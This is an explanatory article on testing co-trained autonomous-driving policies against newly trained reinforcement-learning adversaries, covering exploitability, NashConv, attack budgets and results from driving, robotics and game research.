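# Testing co-trained driving policies against newly trained adversaries

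## What is a co-trained driving policy, and why attack it with a new adversary?

A co-trained driving policy is a program that learned to drive in simulation while a second program, which controlled other traffic, learned to make it fail. Kuutti, Fallah and Bowden (2021), in *ARC*, studied a simple case in which one car follows another on a simulated highway. The driving program controls the rear car's gas and brake pedals and has to keep a safe distance. The second program sets the front car's acceleration and earns more reward the closer the rear car comes, so a rear-end collision earns the most. The front car has to stay between 12 and 30 metres per second and can brake at no more than 6 metres per second squared. The researchers set these limits so that a competent follower could avoid every crash.

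In the run that Kuutti and colleagues plotted, the front cars got better at closing the gap for about a thousand episodes. Then the follower learned to respond, and the front cars' average reward settled at a level corresponding to a two-second gap, which the follower had originally learned to keep. The follower therefore looks safe against the front cars it trained with, but another front car, under the same limits on speed and braking, might find a manoeuvre that none of them had tried. To find out, a tester stops the follower's learning, trains new front cars against it and measures the harm they do.

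### Policy, return and simulator

A policy is a rule that maps what an agent observes to what it does. The follower in the highway case observes three numbers: its own speed, its speed relative to the car ahead, and the time headway, which is the distance to that car divided by the follower's speed. It outputs one number, negative for the brake and positive for the gas. A neural network does the mapping, and its adjustable numbers are the policy's parameters.

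The simulator is software that takes every vehicle's position, speed and action and computes the scene a fraction of a second later. An episode is one run from start to finish. In reinforcement learning, the agent receives a numerical reward for its actions and learns a policy that maximizes the expected total reward, as described in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024). The total reward, usually with later rewards counting for less, is called the return. A typical driving reward adds points for progress along the route and subtracts a large number for a collision or for leaving the road.

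Researchers train driving policies in simulation because dangerous situations are rare in recorded traffic and nobody wants to create them on real roads. But simulation differs from the real world, so a policy can do worse outside it.

### The two-player game

Co-training treats driving as a game between two players with opposed aims. In symbols, the goal is

$$\max_{\theta}\;\min_{\psi\in\Psi}\;J(\theta,\psi),\qquad J(\theta,\psi)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}r_t\right].$$

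θ stands for the parameters of the driving policy and ψ for those of the adversary. The admissible set Ψ contains all adversary behaviours allowed under rules such as the speed and braking limits above. The driving policy's reward at time step t is r<sub>t</sub>, the episode lasts until step T, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. 𝔼 denotes an average over episodes, since traffic and policies both involve chance. J(θ, ψ) is therefore the expected return of driving policy θ against adversary ψ.

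For any given driving policy, the inner minimum is its score against the adversary that hurts it most, called the best response to that policy. The outer maximum then selects the driving policy with the highest worst-case score. In an invented example, policy A scores 95 against a front car that brakes suddenly and 20 against one that keeps slowing and speeding up, while policy B scores 70 and 60. The worst case is 20 for A and 60 for B, so B is better under this objective, although A has the highest single score.

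If the adversary's reward is exactly the negative of the driving policy's, the game is zero-sum. Much driving research relaxes this condition. In *Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Ma, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2019) found that a zero-sum adversary almost always did best by disturbing the car as hard as the rules allowed, and that some policies trained against it became too cautious or never recovered from early failures. They gave the adversary a bonus for staying below the maximum, so that it would search for the smallest disturbance that still caused trouble. In the highway case, the follower has no reward of its own. It is trained directly against the front car's learning objective, with a penalty for straying too far from its original way of driving.

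### How the two players train together

Nobody can search every θ against every ψ, so the two players improve in small steps. In alternating co-training, the driving policy plays a batch of episodes and adjusts θ to raise its return while the adversary's parameters stay fixed. Then the adversary plays its own batch and adjusts ψ to lower that return while θ stays fixed, and the cycle repeats. In simultaneous co-training, both players learn from the same episodes. Kuutti and colleagues did this with up to 50 parallel simulations, each with its own front car, while a single follower learned from all of them.

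*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) introduced the alternating training method, which goes by the same name. In the paper, simulated robots had to walk, hop or balance while adversaries applied forces to parts of their bodies, such as the feet. Ma and colleagues then applied the method to a car that had to keep or change lanes on an empty road while the adversary disturbed its steering and acceleration.

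In the driving work of 2025 and 2026, the adversary is often a generator that starts from recorded traffic and produces whole future paths for the surrounding vehicles. In *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026), for example, the generator proposes several candidate paths for the hostile vehicle in each recorded scene, and a quick calculation estimates the return the current driving policy would earn against each. Training shifts the generator towards the paths with the lowest estimated returns, with a penalty for straying from ordinary traffic, and then switches to the driving policy. *From Attacks to Curricula* (Mei, Nie and colleagues, 2026) adds the condition that some driver could get through the scene safely. When a crash is unavoidable, the return is the same large penalty whatever the policy does, so the policy learns nothing useful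 and tends to become over-cautious. Other adversaries falsify what the car perceives instead of changing the traffic. The one in *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) adds errors to observations such as the distance and speed of the six nearest vehicles.

Two similar methods are easy to confuse with co-training. *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes training a driver among rule-based cars, then an adversary against that driver, and then a driver against the finished adversary. This sequence runs only once, so the adversary never trains against the final driver. The other method is self-play, the starting point of *CounterPlay* (2026), in which all the controlled cars share one policy but each has its own destination, so no car is rewarded for another's failure.

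### Why a good score against the training adversary is ambiguous

After co-training, a driving policy may rarely crash against its training adversary because it is robust. But the same crash rate could also occur because the adversary is weak, and a mediocre driver would have done as well, or because the policy has learned that adversary's particular behavior. For example, a policy trained against an adversary that always brakes at full force may crash often against one that behaves differently.

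The mathematics gives the same warning. Write θ̂ and ψ̂ for the two players at the end of co-training. Since ψ̂ is only one member of the admissible set,

$$J(\hat\theta,\hat\psi)\;\ge\;\min_{\psi\in\Psi}J(\hat\theta,\psi).$$

The left side is the score reported in training, and the right side is the worst-case score in the objective. Apart from noise due to the finite number of episodes, the reported score is at least as high as the worst case, but we can't tell from it how large the gap is. In the invented example, if co-training happened to end with a front car that brakes suddenly, the reported score for policy A would be 95.

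Weak adversaries are a practical worry. Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, warn that a high return for the agent may only mean that its opponent was poor, and that a low return may only mean that the agent was poor. *Keep on Going* (2025), on humanoid robots, notes that the attacker in a zero-sum game is not guaranteed to improve steadily, and that a policy can overfit to an attacker that has stalled. The adversary can also learn faster than its opponent and make training unstable, according to *Taming the Adversary* (2026).

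Learning the adversary's habits is a form of overfitting, in which a model does well on what it trained on and poorly on other cases of the same kind. A driving policy has overfitted to its training adversary when its responses work against that adversary's particular behaviour but fail against others in the same admissible set. If a policy trained against cars that brake at up to 6 metres per second squared fails against one that brakes at 9, the tester has changed the task, so the failure is not evidence of overfitting. Pinto and colleagues cautioned that a robot could overfit to an adversary that never changed, so theirs kept learning. Driving papers repeat this argument. For example, *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* (2026), which trains the two players alternately at an unprotected left turn, says that the alternation avoids overfitting to fixed attack patterns. A changing adversary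 does prevent the policy from simply memorising one attack. But the adversary can still visit only a small part of the admissible set, and the final policy may have specialised in that part.

Published results can also make a weak attack look like overfitting by the policies trained against it. The 2026 paper on preference-guided training reports that driving policies trained by rival methods often did well against their own attacks and worse against unfamiliar ones. For example, policies trained against a heuristic attack crashed in 27.9 per cent of scenes with that attack and in 33.1 per cent with the paper's own adversary. Policies trained on replayed traffic, without either attack, crashed in 31.0 and 37.4 per cent. Since the gap is slightly larger for these policies, the simplest explanation is that the heuristic attack is weaker than the paper's adversary, rather than that the policies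 trained against it overfitted.

### Three opponents for a test

Testing against the training adversary takes the least work, since it already exists. A policy that still crashes often against it has not learned to handle the opponent it trained against, but a low crash rate is consistent with all three explanations.

A transferred adversary is one that learned to attack a different driving policy and that the tester reuses against the policy under test. If it causes crashes while obeying the same limits, it has exposed a real weakness. Vinitsky and colleagues ran this check on simulated robots by swapping adversaries between training runs that differed only in their random starting point. Robots trained with a single adversary scored well against that adversary and very badly against those from other runs. This result also helps to separate the explanations above. The adversaries did great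 damage to robots they had not trained with, so they were not weak in general, and each robot must have learned to handle its own adversary in particular. A transferred adversary that does no harm is much less informative, because it learned to exploit another policy's mistakes and the policy under test may make different ones.

A fresh adversary starts training after co-training has ended, against the frozen policy. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) point out in *Adversarial Policies* that an opponent that no longer learns becomes part of the environment, so the two-player game reduces to an ordinary reinforcement learning problem for the attacker. They also argue that a fixed target is realistic, since developers of safety-critical systems usually validate a model and then freeze it.

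Their experiments show that a new adversary can find weaknesses that the training adversary cannot. In one game, a simulated humanoid has to run past a blocker. An adversary trained against the frozen runner won about 87 per cent of episodes, mostly by lying on the ground in odd positions that disrupted the runner's policy. The researchers then trained the runner further against that adversary, whose win rate fell to around 10 per cent. Testing against that adversary alone would have suggested that the weakness was repaired. But new adversaries trained against the improved runner won at least as often as the first had, this time by tripping it. The improved runner had practised against an adversary that did not adapt, so the case is harsher than full co-training, but the test works the same way on a co-trained policy. Kuutti and colleagues applied it to their highway followers, training five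 new front cars against each finished policy for 2,500 episodes per car.

A fresh adversary comes closest to the inner minimum of the objective, and so to measuring a policy's exploitability. Exploitability is how far the policy's return against its best response falls below the best worst-case return that any policy could secure. But a fresh adversary is only the best attacker the tester managed to train. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, used attackers that falsified robots' observations, and tried 432 attacker configurations on each of six differently defended robot policies. The configurations that did the most harm to one policy were mostly not the ones that did the most harm to another. A tester who reuses settings that worked elsewhere may therefore train a weak attacker and overestimate the policy's robustness.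 When fresh adversaries fail to cause crashes, a reader needs to know the attack budget, meaning how many adversaries the tester trained, for how long, and with how much tuning against that policy.

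## How is exploitability defined, and what does a trained attacker measure?

To define exploitability in symbols, write π for the driving policy (in place of its parameters θ) and v* for the game value, which is what the best possible driving policy earns against its own best response. Then

$$v^*=\max_{\pi}\min_{\psi\in\Psi}J(\pi,\psi),\qquad \delta(\pi)=v^*-\min_{\psi\in\Psi}J(\pi,\psi),$$

where δ(π) is the exploitability of π. It is never negative, because no policy has a worst case above v*. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, use this definition for two-player games such as poker and Go. *Quantifying Feature Importance of Games and Strategies via Shapley Values* (2023) gives the same quantity from the attacker's side, as the payoff of a best response minus the payoff the attacker would get if both players played optimally. In a zero-sum game the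 two versions agree.

### An example with three actions

Suppose a car comes up behind an obstacle. The driving policy can pass on the left, pass on the right or wait, and the adversary can block the left or the right. Each chooses without seeing the other's choice. The driving policy scores 1 for a clear pass, 0 for a blocked pass and 0.6 for waiting.

A policy that always waits earns 0.6 whatever the adversary does. A policy that always passes can guarantee at most 0.5 on average, by tossing a coin to choose a side, because the adversary blocks any side it favours. Mixing waiting with passing also guarantees less than 0.6, so v* is 0.6.

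Now suppose the training adversary always blocked the left. The table compares three driving policies. The drop is how much a policy's return falls when a newly trained adversary, which here finds the exact best response, replaces the training adversary.

| Driving policy | Return against the left-blocker | Worst-case return | Drop | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always pass right | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |
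| Pass left or right by coin toss | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Always wait | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |

The drop and the exploitability differ in the first two rows, and in opposite directions. Writing ψ̂ for the training adversary, the relation between them is

$$J(\pi,\hat\psi)-\min_{\psi\in\Psi}J(\pi,\psi)=\delta(\pi)+\big[J(\pi,\hat\psi)-v^*\big].$$

The bracketed term is the amount by which the training score exceeded v*. For the policy that always passes right it is 0.4, an excess that no policy could have kept against a competent adversary. For the coin-tossing policy it is −0.1, which exactly cancels the exploitability, so the score doesn't fall even though a better policy exists. The drop therefore measures how much the training score overstated the policy's worst-case return, while exploitability measures how far that return is below v*.

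*A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) measured how much scores fell in laser tag when players met opponents they had not trained with. In this game, two players move around a map and score by hitting each other with a light beam. The researchers trained several pairs of players separately and then matched players from different pairs. The combined score fell by 34 per cent on the smallest map and by 72 per cent on the largest. These figures provide little evidence about the worst case, because the new opponents had not trained against the players they met. The researchers reported a separate measure of exploitability for poker.

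Low exploitability doesn't show that a policy drives well unless the return adequately penalizes a lack of progress. In the last row of the table, a car that never passes gets a perfect result, but that result depends on the reward. If the reward for waiting were 0.4 instead of 0.6, v* would be 0.5, the coin-tossing policy would have zero exploitability and the waiting policy would have 0.1. Similarly, according to *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (2016), leading poker programs of the time were substantially more exploitable than a player who folds every hand. Folding every hand loses 0.75 big blinds per hand on average (the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets), whereas programs that treated similar hands as identical lost more than 3 to their worst-case opponents. In the highway study, one of Kuutti and colleagues' followers never crashed into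 a new front car, but it kept an average headway of 21 seconds in ordinary traffic.

### NashConv, and how v* cancels

Research on games more often reports NashConv, which covers both players at once. The name comes from the Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies from which neither player can gain by changing its own policy alone. Lanctot and colleagues define NashConv as the total that the players would gain if each switched to a best response while the other stayed put. For a driving policy π and an adversary ψ̂ in a zero-sum game, this comes to

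$$\mathrm{NashConv}(\pi,\hat\psi)=\max_{\pi'}J(\pi',\hat\psi)-\min_{\psi'\in\Psi}J(\pi,\psi').$$

The formula doesn't contain v* because v* cancels when the driver's and adversary's exploitabilities are added. The driver's exploitability is v* minus its worst case. The adversary's, defined in the same way, is the most that any driving policy can earn against ψ̂, minus v*. The cancellation is convenient because, as Timbers and colleagues note, computing v* is in general as hard as finding an optimal policy.

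The cancellation works only if the highest value the driver can guarantee equals the lowest value the adversary can hold it to, so that v* is the same for both. This is true in finite two-player zero-sum games as long as both players can choose at random. In the example, an adversary that blocks each side half the time holds every driver to 0.6. An adversary that always blocked the same side could not hold every driver below 1, because a driver that always took the other side would get 1.

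NashConv doesn't show which player is weak, which is a drawback for anyone who wants to deploy the driver and discard the adversary. The always-right policy and the left-blocker together have a NashConv of 1, of which 0.6 comes from the driver and 0.4 from the adversary. Replacing the always-right policy with the always-waiting policy lowers NashConv to 0.4, all of it from the adversary. NashConv is still an upper bound on the driver's exploitability, because the adversary's share can't be negative, but this holds only when both best responses are exact.

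Papers also define "exploitability" differently. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) defines it as half of NashConv, or the average winnings of a worst-case opponent that plays each side half the time. *ApproxED* (Martin and Sandholm, 2023) defines it as the full NashConv. The always-right policy with its left-blocker would therefore have an exploitability of 0.6, 0.5 or 1, depending on the definition.

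### Freezing the driver leaves one learner

To compute the driver's exploitability, a tester has to find the minimum over all admissible adversaries. This is a smaller problem than solving the game, for the reason that Gleave and colleagues gave: a frozen opponent is part of the environment. Let s be the current traffic scene, a the driver's action, b the adversary's action and P the simulator's probability of the next scene s′. Once π is fixed, the adversary faces the dynamics

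$$P_\pi(s'\mid s,b)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,P(s'\mid s,a,b).$$

Averaging over the driver's choices leaves an environment that responds to b with fixed probabilities. If the driving policy has a memory, s includes its contents. *Adversarial Deep Reinforcement Learning for Improving the Robustness of Multi-agent Autonomous Driving* (2021) makes the same reduction for driving policies with fixed weights, and Lanctot and colleagues point out that any reinforcement learning algorithm can then search for the best response. During co-training, by contrast, each player's problem changes whenever the other learns.

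Even an adversary that plays the game optimally may be a poor substitute for one trained against the policy being tested. In the example, the optimal adversary blocks each side half the time, and the always-right policy earns 0.5 against it. That is only 0.1 below v*, although the policy's exploitability is 0.6. Timbers and colleagues found the same in Leduc poker, a game with a six-card deck. A player very close to equilibrium won only 30 per cent of what it could have won from a badly flawed opponent, because it played safely and didn't adapt to the opponent's mistakes. An attacker trained against that opponent does adapt, and came within 7 per cent of the exact maximum.

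### An imperfect attacker gives a lower bound

Training rarely finds the exact best response. Write ψ̃ for the attacker that it does find. Since ψ̃ can't do more harm than the best response,

$$ v^*-J(\pi,\tilde\psi)\le\delta(\pi).$$

Apart from sampling noise, the estimate is therefore either right or too low. For example, if an attacker trains too briefly against the always-right policy and blocks the right in only seven of ten episodes, the policy earns 0.3 on average. The tester would then estimate its exploitability at 0.3, half the true value.

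A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, because the tester can replay it, but a failed attack may mean either that the policy is robust or that the search was poor. Further failures never rule out a poor search. Certifying a policy as safe would require showing that no admissible adversary can do serious harm. There are methods for proving this, but Gleave and colleagues judged them practical only in simple environments where the adversary controls few variables.

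In *NashDreamer*, Holeček and Lisý (2026) used trained attackers in two games that were too large for an exact calculation, Battleship on a small board and a card game called Goofspiel. They froze each trained policy, trained ten attackers against it from each side of the game and kept the strongest. They call the result a "budgeted lower bound on NashConv" and compare it only with results from the same attack budget. Averaging over all ten attackers instead of keeping the strongest would have lowered the estimate for one training method in Battleship from 0.82 to 0.61.

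A search has visibly failed when the new attacker does worse against the frozen policy than the opponent the policy already had. Holeček and Lisý flag these cases. Such a result can't mean that the policy is unexploitable, since a more harmful opponent is already known. Likewise, in driving, if a new adversary causes fewer crashes than the training adversary, the search has failed, and the tester should report the training adversary's figure as the better bound.

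Comparisons between policies can still mislead when the attack budgets are equal. Policy A may have a lower estimate than policy B because A is more robust, or because the attack method suits B better. Andam and colleagues found that the most harmful attacker settings differed from one robot policy to the next, which suggests that this is a real concern.

### How much a trained attacker misses

The shortfall can be measured only where the exact answer is available. Timbers and colleagues built attackers that combined reinforcement learning with tree search, which looks ahead through possible sequences of moves. In Leduc poker and Liar's Dice, the harm these attackers did was between 86 and nearly 100 per cent of exact NashConv. The highest figure came from an attacker that stored its estimates in a table, with one entry per situation, and the lowest from one that used a neural network against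 the same target. Driving has far too many situations for a table, so the neural network results are more relevant.

The next experiment used a simplified form of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em with about 44 trillion distinguishable situations. The targets were simple policies whose exact NashConv can be worked out on paper. The learned attacker recovered 99 per cent of the NashConv against a player that bets, calls and folds at random, but only 69 per cent (1.61 of 2.33 big blinds) against one that always calls. The second result is surprisingly poor, since a player that always calls is completely predictable.

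Local best response, a hand-built poker attacker, recovered 99 per cent of the exploitability of the player that always calls. Its rule for judging a position assumes that the opponent will keep calling, which is exactly what that player does. Against the random player it recovered 65 per cent, much less than the learned attacker. Running both methods and keeping the more harmful result each time would have given a nearly exact estimate for both targets. This supports using several kinds of attacker to test driving policies. It also suggests that a figure like 86 per cent would be unreliable as a correction factor for driving, because the shortfall depended on the target and is unknown for a driving policy.

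### Is the effort of finding an exploit informative?

Timbers and colleagues argue that exploitability doesn't capture how hard a player is to exploit. They compare a strong chess program that loses to one very clever line of play with a program that always resigns. Both are maximally exploitable because they lose every game to their best response, but the first is plainly the better player, and an attacker needs more training before it starts to beat it.

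The target in their Go experiment was a program they had trained with the AlphaZero method, which searches ahead before each move. The attacker learned to beat the target however much it searched, but learning took considerably longer when the target searched more. The attacker won because the target passed at the end of the game while the attacker's dead stones were still on the board, and the automatic scoring then gave the attacker the win. Human players would have removed those stones and counted the game for the target.

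In chess, the attacker's training effort is harder to interpret. The attacker learned to beat a version of the target trained for 50,000 batches, but found no way to beat versions trained for 100,000 or more. Timbers and colleagues think that the attacker never won a game against these versions and so had no reward to learn from. Much better opponents than the learned attacker clearly existed, since the target couldn't beat the chess program Stockfish above level 5. A long, failed search reveals little about the target if the attacker never started learning.

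The same could happen in driving when an attacker earns reward only for collisions. If its first few thousand attempts cause none, it cannot tell which attempts came close. The front cars in the highway study avoided this problem because their reward rose steadily as the follower's headway shrank. Training effort can therefore help compare policies that faced the same attacker with the same reward, but changing either one also changes the effort. A weakness that takes longer to find is not necessarily small. The Go exploit took longer to find when the target searched more, but it remained highly effective.

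### When the attacker earns reward only for collisions

The definitions so far assume a zero-sum game, but many driving attackers have a narrower goal than lowering the driver's return. In *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles*, the driving policy must turn left across traffic. Its reward at each step is its speed divided by the limit of 15 metres per second, minus 1 if it collides. The adversary's reward is 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise.

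The reason for the mismatch is that a zero-sum attacker might settle for making the car slow or uncomfortable. An episode can last 30 steps, so holding the car at half speed throughout could lower its score by 15 points compared with driving at the limit, while the penalty for a collision is only 1.

But an attacker that seeks only collisions no longer measures the loss in the driver's full return. Under one strength of attack in this study, a policy trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, completed the turn in 3.5 per cent of episodes and crashed in the other 96.5 per cent. A policy trained with TD3, another standard algorithm, completed the turn in 3.4 per cent of episodes but crashed in only 45 per cent. In about half of its episodes it neither crashed nor finished. The two policies therefore had nearly the same success rate, although the PPO policy crashed about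 twice as often.

If the tester records the driver's full return during such an attack, the result is a valid lower bound on exploitability, though possibly a very loose one, because the attacker wasn't trained to minimize that return. Martin and Sandholm define NashConv for any game as the sum of what each player could gain by changing its policy. With these rewards, that means adding the adversary's gain in collisions to the driver's gain in a mixture of speed and safety. The sum is still zero exactly at a Nash equilibrium, but it no longer measures how much return the driver could lose.

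A tester who cares only about collisions can restore the zero-sum game by redefining the driver's return as minus the probability of a crash. If some policy could avoid every crash against every admissible adversary, v* would then be 0, and exploitability would be the highest crash probability that any admissible adversary could cause. Collision counts against newly trained adversaries would estimate it directly, again from below. However, a policy that never moves may score perfectly. Also, v* may be below 0 even if each crash was avoidable in hindsight. In the example without the option to wait, the driver could have escaped every blocked pass by choosing the other side, but no policy escapes them all because the driver has to choose before knowing which side is blocked. Limits on the adversary therefore affect v* as well as the harm the adversary can cause.

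A broader objection to treating driving as a contest is that driving is partly collaborative. Gleave and colleagues chose zero-sum games for their experiments for this reason, since in partly collaborative games "even the optimal policy may be exploitable". A driver who does well in ordinary traffic relies on other people to brake, keep to their lanes and avoid wrecking their own cars. An adversary that doesn't do these things can harm that driver, and some of the harm results from the driver's normal habits, which suit cooperative traffic.

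### Why driving papers report raw harm

Calculating v* or a best response exactly means working through every possible course of the game. Rudolph and colleagues wrote programs that compute exact exploitability for five games with millions of distinguishable situations, in under two minutes on ordinary hardware. Few such programs had been publicly available for games that large. Full two-player no-limit Texas hold'em has about 10<sup>160</sup> decision points, far too many to enumerate. In driving simulators, positions and speeds vary continuously, so the number of possible situations is infinite.

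A tester also cannot take the best known driving policy and use its measured worst-case value as v*. The true worst-case value of any policy is at most v*, but an imperfect attacker may miss the worst case, so the measured value may be too high. NashConv does not require v*, but it requires a zero-sum game and a second search for a new driving policy against the frozen adversary.

Driving papers usually report the harm itself instead. Kuutti and colleagues count collisions with new front cars, and the left-turn study gives success rates, collision rates and average speeds. For comparing two policies, nothing is lost in principle by leaving out v*. If both face the same admissible set in the same simulator and the tester measures the same return, then

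$$\delta(\pi_A)-\delta(\pi_B)=\min_{\psi\in\Psi}J(\pi_B,\psi)-\min_{\psi\in\Psi}J(\pi_A,\psi),$$

and v* cancels once more. What raw harm can't show is how much of it a better policy could have avoided. The coin-tossing policy earns 0.5 against its best response. If the car is allowed to wait, a better policy exists and the exploitability is 0.1. If it has to pass, v* is itself 0.5 and no policy can do better. A fresh adversary would produce the same score of 0.5 in both cases.

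## How is a test with newly trained adversaries run?

The tester freezes the driving policy, trains several attackers against it, keeps the most harmful one and measures its harm on episodes that played no part in the choice. In outline:

```
freeze the driving policy π
fix what the attacker controls, observes and is rewarded for
for each attacker setting h:
    for each random seed k:
        train attacker ψ[h,k] against π for N steps
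        harm[h,k] = average harm over the selection episodes
ψ* = most harmful attacker found (training adversary included)
report the harm of ψ* on new episodes
```

A setting is one choice of hyperparameters, the numbers that govern how an attacker learns, such as how far its network changes at each update. A seed fixes the random numbers in a run, including the attacker's starting parameters.

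Many policies rescale their observations with running averages from training, and these averages must be frozen along with the driver's network. The software that Andam and colleagues released stores the averages alongside the network. The driver may still choose its actions at random, as long as the probabilities stay fixed.

The attacker's reward determines which weakness it looks for. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning Framework for Benchmarking Collision Avoidance Mechanisms in Autonomous Vehicles* (Behzadan and Munir, 2018) distinguishes three goals for an attacker: hitting the tested car, making it hit something else while staying clear itself, and forcing it off its intended path. A policy may resist one of these attacks and fail against another. The limits on the attacker's speed, braking and position matter as much as the reward, because they determine whether a careful driver could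 have prevented the crash.

New attackers start from random parameters because co-training can end at a point where no small change to the adversary does more harm, although a very different behaviour would. Gleave and colleagues expected their attack to work even when training had ended at such a point, since a random start probably lies outside the region where the two players had settled.

The researchers trained each attacker for 20 million steps, which took about eight hours on four processor cores, whereas the victim policies had trained for at least 680 million. They trained five attackers per victim and scored the best one over 1,000 games. They chose several hyperparameters by trying 100 random combinations on two of the games and did not tune them separately for each victim. In simulated sumo wrestling, the attackers won 62 and 45 per cent of games against two of the three victims,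 less than ordinary opponents already won. The outline includes the training adversary among the candidates in case the search for a stronger attacker fails, as it did here.

Some tests also need a separate attacker for each role. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025), which describes a program for the bluffing game Liar's Poker, trained one attacker for each position at the table. In driving, a tester could train one attacker to start ahead of the tested car, another beside it and another in oncoming traffic.

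The last step of the outline corrects for luck. Suppose twenty attackers each cause a crash in 10 per cent of episodes, and the tester tries each one for 100 episodes. Their scores will vary by chance, and the highest will average about 16 per cent. With 2,000 such attackers and 1,000 episodes each, the highest would still average about 13 per cent. Testing the top scorer on new episodes brings the estimate back to about 10 per cent. Without this step, the reported crash rate may exceed the attacker's true rate, and then it is no longer a safe lower bound on the harm the best response could cause.

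### What may the attacker see?

A black-box attacker observes the traffic and its own reward but has no access to the driver's network. *Training Adversarial Agents to Exploit Weaknesses in Deep Control Policies* (Kuutti, Fallah and Bowden, 2020) uses a lead car as the attacker. The lead car observes the follower's speed and acceleration, the difference in speed and the time headway, and has to learn by trial and error how the follower reacts.

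Other attackers have more access to the driver. The attacker in *Sharpening the Spear* (Fan, Lei and Chang, 2025) sees the action the driver is about to take and then falsifies the driver's observations, using the driver's own network to calculate which small errors will push the driver towards a different action.

Casper, Killian and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming with Mind Reading*, measured how much such access helps. They used a simulated football game in which each policy controls a team of 11, and trained 20 target policies for 50 million steps each. Against every target they trained four kinds of attacker, also for 50 million steps:

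| Attacker | What it sees besides the pitch |
|---|---|
| Black-box | Nothing |
| Action and value | The target's probability for each of 19 actions, and its estimate of its future return |
| Latent | The activations in the last layer of the target's network |
| Full | All of the above |

The action probabilities show the attacker what the target is likely to do next. The target's estimate of its own return helps because the game is close to zero-sum, so the attacker's expected return is roughly the negative of the target's. The activations contain the information that the target's network has extracted from the scene.

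All three white-box attackers, which had some internal access, beat the black-box attacker (p = 0.006 for the action-and-value attacker and p ≤ 0.00002 for the two that saw activations). The two that saw activations did as well after 5 million steps as the black-box attacker did after 50 million. A tester who stopped at 5 million steps would have found much less harm with black-box attackers than with these two, against the same policies.

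In this game, the target computed its probabilities and activations from a scene that the attacker could also see, so a black-box attacker with enough training could have learned to predict them. Internal access made that learning unnecessary but did not make the attacker more powerful in principle. White-box attackers are useful for testing, even if no hostile road user would ever have such access, because the behaviour they discover may be possible without it.

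The test changes if the adversary can see the outcome of the policy's random choices before it acts. Suppose a car decides by coin toss whether to pass an obstacle on the left or right, and the adversary can block one side. The car earns 0.5 on average if the adversary has to pick a side without knowing the car's choice, but 0 if the adversary sees the coin land first. The policy is the same in both cases, but the second adversary has an easier task. A tester who allows this should say so, and should not compare the result with one from a test that doesn't.

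Casper and colleagues argue that outside auditors may need internal access for a thorough evaluation. Their football result supports this, but it comes from one game. They also co-trained a simulated running robot with white-box adversaries and found no clear improvement over ordinary adversaries.

### How many attackers are enough?

Suppose one training run finds a particular exploit with probability *p*. If *n* runs are independent, the chance that all of them miss it is

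$$(1-p)^n.$$

If each run has a 20 per cent chance of finding the exploit (*p* = 0.2), the chance that every run misses it is 33 per cent with five runs and about 1 per cent with twenty. Fourteen runs are enough to bring that chance below 5 per cent. If *p* is only 0.02, the chance that twenty runs all miss the exploit is 67 per cent.

By the same formula, a few failed runs are only weak evidence that no exploit exists. If each run had a 45 per cent chance of finding one, five runs would still all fail in about one test in twenty. Twenty runs would all fail about as often if each had a 14 per cent chance.

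These figures assume that every run has the same chance. In practice, *p* depends on the attack method, its settings and the length of training, as well as on the driving policy. If the learning rate is far too high, *p* may be close to zero, and running a hundred new seeds won't help.

Andam and colleagues (September 2026) trained 2,328 attackers against each policy, where earlier work had typically used 30 to 200. The attackers were of three types, numbering 1,296, 600 and 432. The group of 1,296 used the 432 settings mentioned earlier, with three seeds each. The finding that the best settings differ from policy to policy comes from this group, where the lists of the most harmful 5 per cent of settings, about 22 per policy, had little overlap.

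Low overlap could partly be due to chance, if many settings were about equally harmful and luck decided which were listed. But some policies kept a good return against most attackers and had a very low return against a few. For these policies, the test result depends heavily on whether the tester tries the settings that produce those few attackers.

These attackers falsified the observations of simulated robots rather than driving cars in traffic. Traffic attackers trained by reinforcement learning also have hyperparameters, so they are likely to have the same problem, but the robot results don't show how many settings a driving test needs to try.

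Testing all six policies took about 8,292 processor-core hours per robot, not counting the time spent training and choosing them. A smaller search may do almost as well. One comparison used 7, 14, 28 or 56 randomly drawn settings instead of the full grid. None of these searches found a stronger attack than the grid had, but the larger ones came close to matching it.

A better training method can also raise *p*. Fan and colleagues collected successful attacks from earlier work, trained a network to imitate them and used it to guide new attackers early in training. In simulated left turns and motorway merges, the guided attackers raised the collision rate by over 10 per cent compared with attackers that learned from scratch. Both groups trained for 512,000 steps against the same frozen drivers. Because guidance steers the search towards known weaknesses, a tester who uses it should also run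 some attackers without it.

Behzadan and Munir recommended using the same attacker configuration for every system under test, because different configurations can give different results. But the results of Andam and colleagues suggest that any single configuration will be weak against some systems. The sensible compromise is to run the same search against every policy, with the same settings, seeds and training steps, and test each policy against the strongest attacker found for it.

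### Two early tests in driving

In 2018, Behzadan and Munir proposed using trained attackers as a benchmark for collision avoidance. In the racing simulator TORCS, they compared a driver trained by reinforcement learning with one that planned its path using a model of the car's motion. The attacker earned 200 points for hitting the tested car and lost points in proportion to the distance between the two cars.

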